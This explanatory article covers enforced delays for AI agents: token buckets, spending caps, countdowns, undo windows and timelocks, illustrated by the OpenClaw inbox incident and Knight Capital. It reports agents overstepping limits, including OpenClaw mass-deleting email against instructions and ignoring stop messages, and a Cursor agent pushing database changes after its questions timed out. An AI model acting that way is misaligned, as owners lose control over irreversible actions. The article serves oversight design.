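# Slowing AI agents on purpose: rate limits, countdowns, undo windows and recovery periods

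## Why people cannot keep up with AI agents, and the kinds of enforced delay

An enforced delay is any waiting time or speed limit that an AI agent cannot waive for itself. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. An action is one call to a tool that can change something outside the model, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Agents can act faster than a person can read about their actions, and a delay gives the person some time to notice and object before the result becomes permanent. The idea is older than AI agents. Email services hold outgoing mail for a few seconds, banks cap daily withdrawals, and stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

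### The OpenClaw inbox case

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that an agent had raced through her inbox deleting mail while she tried and failed to stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger that had become popular only weeks before, according to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026). Yue ran it on a Mac mini at home and gave it instructions through a chat app. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) pointed out that clearing the user's inbox is the first thing the OpenClaw website advertises.

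In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Yue said she had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model works from a context window, a limited stretch of text that includes the chat and every email the agent has opened. When the window fills up, the agent software compacts the older text by replacing it with a shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail each time. According to Yue, the summary left out her instruction to wait but kept the task of cleaning up the inbox.

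That is her own diagnosis, though it fits how the software works. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against her diagnosis, because her question had just restated the rule and a language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is often unreliable.

Yue's screenshots, also described on Willison's page, show the agent searching the inbox twenty messages at a time, then moving to what it labelled a "nuclear option": putting everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

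Her messages probably failed because OpenClaw treats only certain phrases as a stop command, and only when the phrase is the whole message. PC Gamer quoted a reply on X telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, but she never sent that word alone. In release notes from just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" to the list of phrases. Both were in her screenshots, and it seems likely that neither counted as a stop command when she typed it.

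Any message that is not a stop command goes to the agent as ordinary chat and has to wait. *Command queue*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes several modes. In the one it lists as the default, a new message reaches the model only after the model's current batch of tool calls has finished. Other modes hold the message until the entire run ends, and one older mode aborts the run. Elsewhere, the documentation says that an ordinary message does not interrupt a tool call already under way. These pages may describe a later version than Yue's. An unsigned guide, *streaming and queue mode*, lists the default as the mode that holds messages until the run ends. If Yue's copy worked that way, her pleas waited in a queue while the agent carried out the deletions she was trying to stop.

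Accounts of how much she lost vary. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands of messages vanished. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, as Ahmed reported. Çıtak gives a figure of more than 200 emails without citing a source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is the most cautious, recording an attempt to delete emails and giving no count. The figure with the clearest origin comes from the agent, which told Yue that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The evidence supports little beyond the agent's count, and that count includes archived emails, which leave the inbox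 but stay in the account.

### Commit points and response times

According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, a deleted Gmail message stays in the Trash folder for 30 days, during which the user can recover it. After that, nobody can restore it from the Trash. An action's commit point is the moment after which the system that took the action can no longer withdraw it, and a trashed email reaches that point 30 days after it leaves the inbox. So Yue probably had time to get her messages back, though it is unclear whether she did. If the agent had sent hundreds of replies to her contacts, each one would have passed its commit point within seconds.

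The other quantity that matters is response time, measured from when an action is announced or begun to when a person's stop takes effect. In Yue's case it was at least the three minutes or so between her first and last messages, plus the run to the computer. She had decided by 6:01 that she wanted the agent to stop and spent the rest of the time finding a way to stop it, so thinking or reacting faster would not have helped her much.

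If an agent takes *r* actions a minute and the response time is *T* minutes, the agent will have taken about *r* × *T* actions by the time the stop works. If each action passes its commit point immediately, all of them are permanent. If the commit point comes *d* minutes after each action begins, and the stop also cancels pending actions, only the actions older than *d* minutes are permanent. That makes about *r* × (*T* − *d*) actions, or none if *d* is longer than *T*.

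If an agent deletes 60 emails a minute and its owner needs five minutes to stop it, she loses 300 emails when there is no delay. If the software allows only ten deletions a minute, she loses 50. If the agent runs at full speed but each deletion stays reversible for two minutes, she loses 180, and if it stays reversible for ten minutes, she loses none. Slowing the agent and delaying the point at which its actions become permanent are therefore separate remedies, and a system can use both. Slowing the agent does little when a single action can do all the damage, as when an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds.

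None of this works unless the delay is enforced. Yue told the agent to wait for her, but her instruction existed only as text in the context window, and nothing in the software kept the agent from deleting mail without her permission. After the incident, the agent wrote a stricter rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Text in that file survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware explains, so the new rule should last longer than the old one, but the software still doesn't enforce it. Google's servers do enforce Gmail's 30-day delay, whatever the agent's context window contains, though an agent with permission to empty the Trash could cut it short.

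### Four kinds of delay

The main kinds of enforced delay differ in whether the delay comes before or after an action has a visible effect, and in whether it applies to one action or a stream of them.

| | Before the visible effect | After the visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Countdown: a laptop announces that it will restart in 60 seconds and offers a cancel button | Undo window: an email program displays "sent" but holds the message for a few more seconds |
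| A stream of actions | Rate limit: a cash machine pays out no more than a set sum per day | Recovery window: a Trash folder keeps deleted mail for 30 days |

A countdown is a wait between announcing an action and running it, and the action runs unless someone cancels it. Nothing changes during the wait, so cancelling leaves nothing to undo. However, a countdown only helps if the announcement reaches someone.

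With an undo window, an action looks finished to the user, but the system holds it back for a short period so the user can cancel it. This suits mistakes that people notice only once they see the result, such as a wrong name in a message's address line. The sender can still take the message back because the recipient sees nothing until the window closes.

A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much money or data, may pass in a given time. Unlike the other three kinds of delay, it does not move the commit point. If someone uses a stolen card at a cash machine, the first withdrawal is as final as it would be without a cap, but the cap limits how much more they can take before the owner finds out that the card is gone.

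A recovery window is a period after a deletion has visibly taken effect during which someone can still restore the data. It fits the grid least neatly of the four delays because it also works for a single file. It is in the bottom row because its main use with agents is to reverse a whole run of deletions. It is also the only one of the four that routinely lasts for days or weeks, so it can help a person who was asleep when the agent went wrong. However, the data is unavailable in the meantime, and a business that needs it to run stops until somebody restores it.

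### When nobody answers

Yue had asked for an approval gate, which holds an action until a person approves it, rather than any of these. A gate and a countdown can look almost the same on a screen, with a description of the action and a button or two. But if nobody presses anything, the action runs when the countdown ends, whereas a gate keeps holding it.

Both defaults can fail when the owner is away. If a countdown expires at three in the morning, a harmful action goes through and the owner finds out hours later. A gate would block that action, but it would also block the many harmless ones the owner wanted done by morning. That is usually the milder failure, but some delays do damage, as when a security fix waits all weekend for approval. A gate that keeps holding up ordinary work also gives its owner a reason to approve actions without reading them.

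Which default is better for an unattended action depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a mistake, *H* the harm from letting a mistake through and *D* the harm from delaying a good action. When nobody responds, a countdown lets the action proceed, with an average harm of *p* × *H*, and a gate blocks it, with an average harm of (1 − *p*) × *D*. Suppose one deletion in a hundred is a mistake, and a mistaken deletion does a thousand times as much harm as a late one. If the harm of a delay is 1, the average harm is 10 with the countdown and about 1 with the gate, so the gate is better. For tidying a calendar, a mistake might do only twice as much harm as a delay. At the same error rate, the average harm is then 0.02 with the countdown and still about 1 with the gate, so the countdown is better.

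The chance that somebody is watching does not affect this comparison if it is the same for gates and countdowns, but in practice it may differ. An agent stuck at a gate produces nothing, so its owner eventually checks why, whereas an agent working through a series of countdowns looks from the outside as if it is running normally.

Operators can also impose delays when something looks wrong. An international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Yue. Its section on managing agents includes a principle of interruptibility: people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should have no way to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to build graduated forms of intervention, starting with throttling and pausing, then isolating the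 agent, and finally shutting it down. Throttling here means that an operator imposes or tightens a rate limit on an agent already at work. It is a useful first step because it reduces the harm the agent does while somebody investigates, and causes little disruption if the alarm turns out to be false. Under the same guidance, the override controls should be system-level privileges outside the agent's own reasoning. OpenClaw's stop phrases worked at least partly in that way, but Yue's other messages did not.

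Assessing a delay means checking whether it is longer than a person's response time, including the minutes they may spend looking for a stop command that works. It also means checking whether anyone looks during the delay, as Yue could because she happened to be holding her phone, and whether they recognise the danger. It matters, too, how much the waiting gets in the way on days when the agent is doing nothing wrong, and whether the delay is still switched on after some months of those days.

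## Limits on how many actions an agent may take in a given time

Software can enforce a limit of ten deletions a minute in several ways. It might force a six-second gap after each deletion, or allow ten at once and then block any more until the minute is over. A common design, the token bucket, allows the agent short bursts but limits its average rate over longer periods.

### The token bucket

A token bucket is a counter that holds at most *b* tokens and starts full. Each action uses one token. New tokens arrive at a rate of *r* per minute, and any that arrive while the bucket is full are lost. When the bucket is empty, the next action either waits for a token or fails with an error. An agent that files three emails and then pauses never runs out, but one stuck in a loop empties the bucket within seconds and can then act only as fast as new tokens arrive.

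AI developers also use "token" for the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a token bucket for all agents that use the same account key from a model provider, but that bucket limits text per minute. Below, a token is permission for one action.

Suppose an agent starts doing harm while the bucket is full, and a person's command to stop it takes effect *T* minutes later. The agent can use the *b* tokens already in the bucket plus the *r* × *T* tokens that arrive before it stops. So it can take at most *b* + *r* × *T* harmful actions, however fast it is.

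If an agent's bucket holds 10 tokens and refills at 6 a minute, the agent can delete at most 40 emails in the five minutes a person needs to stop it. Without the cap, an agent deleting two emails a second would delete 600 in that time. If the capped agent had already emptied its bucket with ordinary work before it went wrong, it could delete at most 30.

The limit helps much less when nobody is around. If the owner sleeps for eight hours, the same bucket allows 10 + 6 × 480 = 2,890 deletions. Setting the refill rate to zero turns the bucket into a total quota of *b* actions, however long the owner is away. However, an agent doing useful work also stops after *b* actions, until somebody grants it more.

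Designers also have to choose between making a blocked action wait and refusing it. *Rate Limiting and Throttle*, a guide to designing agents, recommends waiting, because an agent that gets an error may retry and add to the load. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends refusing new tasks once the queue is full, so that they don't pile up indefinitely. A long queue is also a problem when someone tries to stop an agent, because the waiting actions will still run unless the stop clears them too.

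### Limits for servers and limits for people

Most rate limits exist to keep a server from being overloaded or to share it fairly among customers. A limit meant to give a person time to react needs a different calculation. If the owner can accept at most *L* bad actions, the refill rate should be no higher than (*L* − *b*) / *T*, where *b* is the largest burst allowed and *T* is the time the owner needs to react. An owner who can accept 20 wrong deletions, allows bursts of 5 and needs five minutes to react would set the rate at 3 a minute at most. A server could probably handle thousands a minute, so a limit meant only to protect the server could be far higher.

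Pan's *The Rate Limit You Set for Humans* describes how rate limits are usually chosen. In its example, a product manager sees that the busiest customer makes about 20 requests a minute and sets the limit at five times that, or 100 a minute. Nobody reaches the limit because people don't click that fast. Then a customer connects an agent that makes a request every 30 milliseconds and reaches the limit in three seconds.

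That limit can be both too strict and too loose for an agent. It interrupts legitimate work, such as updating a thousand customer records at once. Yet at 100 deletions a minute, an owner who needs five minutes to react could still lose 500 emails. Pan proposes replacing the single limit with two: an allowance based on what the customer pays for, and a cut-off triggered by signs of malfunction, such as constant retries after errors. Both mainly benefit the platform. An agent that deleted the wrong emails at a moderate rate, with no failed requests, would stay within the allowance and might never trigger the cut-off.

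*Rate Limiting and Throttle* suggests sending a human reviewer no more than five items an hour, on the grounds that someone who receives 50 items in five minutes will approve them all without proper checks. The guide says a person can carefully review five to ten items an hour but offers no data, and the real figure must depend heavily on what the items are.

### What to count

The bound of *b* + *r* × *T* only holds if every harmful action draws on the same bucket. If *k* agents each have their own bucket, the bound becomes *k* × (*b* + *r* × *T*). Twenty agents, each with a bucket like the one described above, could delete 800 emails in five minutes while staying within their individual limits of 40.

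A single bucket for each user would fix that, but Pan points out that a background agent can use up the allowance and lock its own user out. He recommends a separate bucket for each combination of customer, resource and type of work, such as a person at a keyboard, a scheduled job or an autonomous agent. A runaway agent then slows down only the customer's other agents.

A bucket often limits damage best when it is attached to whatever the agents could harm. If all agents working on one mailbox share a bucket, the bound stays at 40 however many agents there are. They also compete for tokens, so a busy but harmless agent can delay the others.

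A limit on the number of actions fails when some actions do far more than others. Suppose an email program lets an agent trash 500 messages with one call. A limit of forty calls would still let the agent trash 20,000 messages, so the limit should apply to messages instead. In the OpenClaw inbox case, the agent's plan to trash everything older than a certain date might have needed only a few such calls.

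The same problem arises with data theft, because one upload can contain an entire customer list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends capping the size and rate of an agent's output to make covert leaks harder. Changing the unit a limit counts does not help when a single action does all the damage, as in the PocketOS deletion.

### GitHub's limits on agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents automatically on software projects hosted on GitHub. A workflow is a set of automated steps that starts when something happens in the project, such as a user reporting a bug. The agent has read-only access and submits the changes it wants as a list of requests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that other software filters this list and carries out the permitted requests only after the agent has exited. The filter is there partly because a rogue agent could overwhelm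 a project's maintainers with pointless bug reports and code changes.

The main limits are quotas for each run. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent may by default open one issue (a bug report or task), post one comment, propose one code change and close up to ten proposed changes. Project owners can raise these numbers. Because the quota doesn't refill during a run, the harm from one run doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts, though the total harm depends on how often the workflow runs.

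By default, an agent can also assign work to only one other agent. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that if a workflow could start three agents and each of those could start three more, the number of agents would grow exponentially. The fifth round would add 243 agents, whereas with a cap of one, each round adds one. *Rate Limiting Controls* gives a default cap of one for launching other workflows, but *Safe Outputs* gives three. A cap of three would allow the same growth if the launched workflows could launch others.

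GitHub runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine. It also imposes delays of ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between workflow launches, which users cannot turn off. Assigning five agents therefore takes about 40 seconds. GitHub says these delays "prevent burst patterns and spread load over time", so they mainly protect servers. A maintainer would rarely be able to notice a problem and step in within 40 seconds.

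Other limits have large exemptions. Project owners can restrict how often each user may trigger a workflow, such as to five times an hour, but by default the limit doesn't apply to anyone with permission to change the project's code. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* (2026), a draft, caps the cost of AI models at $50 per workflow over any 24 hours and $10 per run. Owners can disable the daily cap, and it doesn't apply to runs that a person starts by hand, because GitHub doesn't want to block runs that a user deliberately requested.

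GitHub's *Cost Management* calls runs started by hand "naturally rate-limited", but that is true only if a person starts them. The draft specification treats a run as manual if certain routing data is missing, and it accepts runs started from GitHub's command-line tool. An agent using that tool through its owner's account would presumably count as a person and be exempt from the daily cap.

### Spending limits

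Rate limits suit payments well because the amount spent measures the harm. A dollar cap limits the loss even if the agent spends everything on one purchase.

The payments company Stripe lets businesses issue cards to agents. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes limits on each purchase and on spending over a longer period, as well as cards that work only once. If a business sets no limits of its own, a new card is limited to $500 a day, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. A separate limit of $10,000 applies to every purchase. Businesses have to contact Stripe support to remove either default.

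Stripe also lets a business set a single limit across all of a cardholder's cards. Under that limit, giving an agent more cards doesn't increase its allowance, but registering each agent as a separate cardholder would.

These limits are not exact. Stripe's daily totals restart at midnight UTC, so an agent with a $500 limit could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. The running total can also be up to 30 seconds out of date. With a 30-second delay, an agent making two $100 purchases a second could spend $6,000 before its $500 limit took effect. The delay doesn't affect a limit on each purchase, which needs no running total. Software spending caps can also be exceeded. GitHub's command-line coding tool, for example, lets the model finish a response that is under way when the session reaches its limit.

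Businesses can have their own software approve or decline each purchase. Stripe suggests a velocity check, which flags an agent that attempts an unusual number of purchases in a short time. By default, the software has two seconds to respond before the card's standing rules apply. A person can't review a purchase that quickly, so the software has to decline suspicious purchases automatically and people can investigate later. Stripe's consumer wallet for agents launched with an approval gate instead. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that a person must approve every purchase, and that the company plans to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without approval.

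A spending limit offers little protection if the agent can raise it. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase has users set the maximum per payment and per session in a part of the wallet that agents cannot use. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, limits an agent's wallet to 100 USDC a month by default and emails a one-time code to confirm any change. An agent that can read its owner's inbox, as OpenClaw could, might be able to get that code. Circle's checks also don't cover permissions the owner has already given another party to withdraw money from the wallet.

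### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software. This was ordinary automated trading software, but the failure shows how much a limit's effectiveness depends on what it counts and whether it acts automatically. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

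Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When certain orders reached the eighth server, they activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the exchanges without checking whether the customer's order had already gone through. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

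A cap on the router's total orders per minute might not have helped much. The router normally handled at least one percent of all trading in listed US shares, so the cap would have had to allow many legitimate orders. The amount saved would have depended on the router's usual order rate, which the SEC does not give.

A cap on the number of trades per customer order would have worked far better. With a limit of 100, the 212 small orders from retail investors could have produced at most 21,200 trades, about half a percent of the actual number. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Such a check could have caught the excess even sooner.

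Knight already had a dollar limit that might have stopped the losses almost at once if it had been connected to something that could block new orders. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in others. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic block might also have interrupted legitimate trading, but that would have cost far less than the actual loss.

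It is less clear that extra time would have saved Knight. In the hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw the positions growing in a monitoring tool, but it didn't display the limits and its figures lagged. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which triggered the same fault there. A slower router would have done less damage in those 45 minutes, but staff might have spent longer trying to repair it. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

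### Order throttles

European rules for algorithmic trading require a limit that takes effect even if no one has noticed a problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to cap the number of messages they send to exchanges and to have throttles that count how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeated runs, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

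This throttle combines a quota with an approval gate. The system trades freely up to the set number of runs, then stops until a person turns it back on, however long that takes. The regulation lets each firm choose the number. If it is too low, employees may get used to turning the system back on without looking into why it stopped, and if it is too high, most of the damage may happen before the throttle stops trading.

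Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A firm may submit a particular order that the controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after a check by its risk managers and authorisation from a designated person.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to set their own caps on how many orders each member sends per second, partly to keep the exchanges' systems within capacity. Such a cap slows a faulty trading program but lets it continue all day, whereas the firm's own throttle stops it.

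An email program could use the same kind of throttle by locking deletion after 40 messages until the owner unlocks it. An agent that went wrong overnight would then delete 40 emails instead of 2,890. An agent that was correctly clearing out 3,000 old newsletters would also stop at 40, leaving 2,960 in the inbox until the owner unlocked deletion.

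## Countdowns and undo windows before an action takes effect

Gmail's Undo Send holds an email for a few seconds before sending it, and software that runs an agent can delay the agent's actions in much the same way. Rate limits, by contrast, don't make individual actions any easier to undo.

### How Undo Send works

When a user presses Send, Gmail displays "Message sent" beside an Undo button but holds the message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). If the user presses Undo in that time, Gmail cancels the message. Otherwise, it goes to the recipient's mail server. Google introduced the feature as an experiment in 2009 and made it official six years later (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Gmail now officially lets you ‘Undo Send’ those really embarrassing e-mails*).

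The end of the timer is the commit point. After that, Gmail users cannot recall a message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. A copy is now on a server that the sender's email provider may not control, so any recall would depend on the recipient's system deleting it, and the recipient may already have read it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the stop controls in agent software, similarly notes that rejecting a payment achieves nothing once it has gone through.

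Undo Send offers less protection when an agent does the sending. If the agent presses Send in its own browser, the Undo button appears in that browser, and the owner may be looking at another screen. An agent that sends 60 emails a minute with a 30-second undo window has about 30 messages pending at any moment, so the owner also needs one button that cancels them all.

### The same sequence for an agent

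A countdown built for agents would have five steps:

1. Announce: the agent calls a tool, for example to delete old emails. Software outside the agent intercepts the call instead of running it.
2. Queue: the software stores the exact call and the time at which it will run. It converts a description such as "everything older than 15 February" into a fixed list of messages, so that the deletion can't grow during the wait.
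3. Notify: the software tells the owner what will happen, on a device the owner is using.
4. Wait: the timer runs, and the agent has no means of shortening it.
5. Cancel or run: if the owner cancels, the software discards the call and informs the agent. If not, it runs the stored call and reports the result.

The software has to send the notice because agents often mention a problem only after they have acted, or not at all. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that matched more than one record. In one version, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation anyway. In 63% of those runs, its final message mentioned the other match, too late for the user to stop the cancellation. Of the 12 agents that acted in that version, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

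### What the notice should contain

The owner needs to know what the action will affect, how much of it, whether anyone can reverse it and how much time is left before it starts. "Cleaning up your inbox" gives none of this. A better notice would read: "Move 2,300 emails dated before 15 February to the Trash. You can restore them for 30 days. Starts in 45 seconds."

Existing approval requests cover some of these points. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can send a request that includes the command, the folder it will run in and a reason, or, for network access, the host. None of the listed fields covers whether the action can be undone. The user also has to work out the scope from the command, and a command that deletes a folder doesn't show how many files are inside.

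Reversibility is the hardest of the four to state because it depends on more than the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by what the actor could restore or compensate for with the recovery tools it has. Deleting a file might belong in a milder class if the system has a working backup. The paper also cautions that an action can do serious harm before any compensation arrives. For example, a refund for a wrongly cancelled flight doesn't get the traveller home.

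Online services could supply this information. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, suggests that services return an "undo context" with every response, giving the deadline and any other limits on reversing the call. When one request involves several services, the software passes on the earliest deadline. If an agent books a flight that is free to cancel for 24 hours and a hotel that is free to cancel for two, the owner has two hours to cancel the whole trip for free. But an undo context arrives only after the call has run, so services would need to publish the same terms in advance for a countdown to use them.

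Some actions cannot be undone. For a sent email, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the user so plainly and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up message. A countdown notice should include that warning, so that the user sees it while they can still stop the action.

### What the agent can do during the wait

The simplest choice is for the agent to do nothing until the countdown ends. It could also do unrelated work, which wouldn't be wasted if the owner cancels the action, or check whether the pending action is a good idea.

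*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight first, then discovered that no suitable alternative existed, leaving the user with no flight. If the booking software had delayed the cancellation by two minutes, an agent could have looked for seats in that time and withdrawn the cancellation when it found none. This works only if the agent searches during the delay, which would probably require an instruction or a rule in the software.

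Building on the pending action is riskier. Suppose an agent queues an email offering a client a discount, then starts work on an invoice at the lower price. If the owner cancels the email, the invoice is wrong. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the general problem of later steps building on an unverified assumption that an agent made at an early step. The software would need to record which actions depend on the pending one and cancel them along with it. Drafting the invoice during the wait is fairly safe, but the agent should not send it until the email has gone out.

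Test versions of Codex's command-line program from September 2026 let the agent keep working while it waits for the user to answer a question, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a post on an independent blog. For example, the agent might ask whether a renamed piece of code should still work under its old name and carry on with the rest of the job. The user can answer whenever convenient, but the agent could have to redo some of the work if the answer comes late.

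### Timers in agent products

Few agent products appear to put a countdown on actions. AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution* recommends a countdown of five seconds to several minutes before sending emails, committing code or charging payments. It lists the agent in Cursor, a code editor, as an example but gives no details, and the Cursor timers that users have described apply to questions rather than to actions.

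Auto-answer timers are more common. The agent asks its user a question, and if the user doesn't answer in time, the software picks an answer or lets the agent continue without one. The agent may then take many actions based on an answer the user never gave.

Roo Code, a coding agent, has had such a timer since July 2025. If the user switches it on, it selects the agent's first suggestion after 60 seconds, or after any period from 1 to 300 seconds that the user chooses, according to Roo Code's *Auto-Approving Actions*. Clicking another suggestion or typing a reply cancels the timer. In December 2025, Roo Code released a fix for a fault that could let the timer fire after the user had started typing (Roo Code, 2025). Roo Code also pauses for a second by default after it edits a file, but that delay gives the editor's error checker time to run and is too short for a person to use.

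Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, briefly had a timer that was on by default. If a user left a question unanswered for 60 seconds, the agent chose an answer and continued. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* criticised the limit as too short. In a Hacker News discussion, Thariq, the engineer responsible for the change, said that questions had been blocking long jobs while users were away. He apologised and agreed that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes. He added that he had not designed the questions as a safety gate, but that some users had come to treat them as one.

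Anthropic had already made waiting for the user's answer the default again by the time Tsukuboshi (2026) wrote *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. He explains that users can still choose a timeout, such as 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, and that the software takes whichever option is selected when it expires.

*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells tools for agents, reports that Codex had its own 60-second timer on some questions and, as of 31 July 2026, no setting to turn it off. The agent can include a time limit when it asks the question. If the agent sets how long its user has to answer, it is not subject to an enforced delay, even if the screen shows a countdown. Mercer suggests instructing the agent to leave the limit out and adding a small program that removes it if the agent includes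 it anyway.

A fault in Cursor closed the agent's questions before the user had answered them. In a bug report titled *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user tested this by leaving eight dialogs unanswered, each with one to four questions. They closed after anywhere from 18 minutes to more than three hours, and an earlier one had closed after 44 seconds. Each time, the agent received a message that the user had skipped the questions. Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped idle connections and later said that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting for a reply.

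Another Cursor user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that an agent in planning mode carried out its plan after its questions timed out. It was supposed to stop after writing the plan, but it also tried to push changes to a database.

### Blockchain timelocks

Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, delays changes to its own rules by days. It runs as a set of programs on a public blockchain, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes to them. According to Compound's documentation, anyone with more than 25,000 COMP can propose a change, and voting lasts three days. If a majority votes in favour, with at least 400,000 votes, the change enters a program called the Timelock and can take effect two days later.

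A change in a timelock doesn't run by itself when the wait ends. OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard code for blockchain programs, describes a scheduled operation as moving from "waiting" to "ready", and somebody then has to execute it. In Compound's version, the change lapses if nobody executes it within 14 days, according to *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*, a personal blog post. An agent's action, by contrast, would run at the end of a countdown even if everyone had forgotten about it.

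According to the same post, Compound enforces the wait by giving only the Timelock the authority to alter Compound's other programs. The voting program can only queue, execute or cancel changes in the Timelock. The equivalent for an agent would be to give the deletion password to the queue instead of the agent.

Timelocks also help people who have no power to cancel a change. A lender who dislikes a new way of setting interest rates can withdraw her money before the change takes effect. *Timelock*, from another blockchain project, Braintrust, calls this pattern "time-delayed, opt-out". Braintrust gives at least seven days' notice and lists pending changes on a public dashboard. A company could do the same with an agent that plans to empty a shared folder, so that employees could copy out what they need. However, the notice helps only those who look at it, and few people may leave even when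 they have time to.

The wait also applies to repairs. If Compound had no faster route, fixing a known fault would take at least five days from the start of the vote, and anyone could exploit the fault in the meantime.

A countdown can also protect people against a late change of outcome. GoodDollar's *CompoundVotingMachine* has no timelock but keeps a vote open for two days by default after it passes. If the result flips, the program postpones execution so that at least 24 hours remain to vote. Agent software could restart the countdown whenever an agent changes an action it has announced.

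### When silence counts as consent

The main objection to countdowns is that they treat silence as consent, when the owner may be asleep, in a meeting or still typing a refusal. Mercer argues that silence should never authorise deletions, purchases, messages to outsiders or new permissions. For overnight automations, Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends keeping approval prompts on, because it is safer for a job to stall than for an agent to run out of control.

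However, a user's approval can be little more evidence that they checked an action than their silence would be. Claude Code asks by default before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. With a countdown, users need to click only when something looks wrong.

Suppose the owner is present, and a countdown places no burden on them unless they cancel. As before, *p* is the chance of a mistake and *H* the harm it does. Let *g* be the chance that the owner catches a mistake at an approval gate, and *w* the chance that they catch it during a countdown. Compared with a countdown, the gate prevents an extra *p* × *H* × (*g* − *w*) of harm per action on average. The gate is worth having only if this reduction exceeds the burden of answering it.

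Suppose one action in a hundred is a mistake, and the owner catches 60% of mistakes at an approval gate but only 40% during a countdown. If a mistake takes ten minutes to repair, the gate saves an average of 1.2 seconds of repair time per action compared with the countdown. Answering the approval request might take five seconds, so the countdown is better. If a mistake takes ten hours to repair, the gate saves 72 seconds per action and is clearly better. Countdowns therefore suit frequent actions that do moderate harm when they go wrong, such as filing emails or editing a calendar.

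None of that holds when the owner is away, because *w* falls to zero. Software could start a countdown only if the owner has been active in the last minute or so, and use an approval gate otherwise. It should also stop the timer as soon as the owner opens the notice. In the Codex test versions, the countdown on a question disappears once the user opens the question or starts to answer. In Cursor 3.7.40, by contrast, a question timed out with a half-typed answer in the box, according to a user's test in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*.

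## Making sure a delayed action can still be stopped

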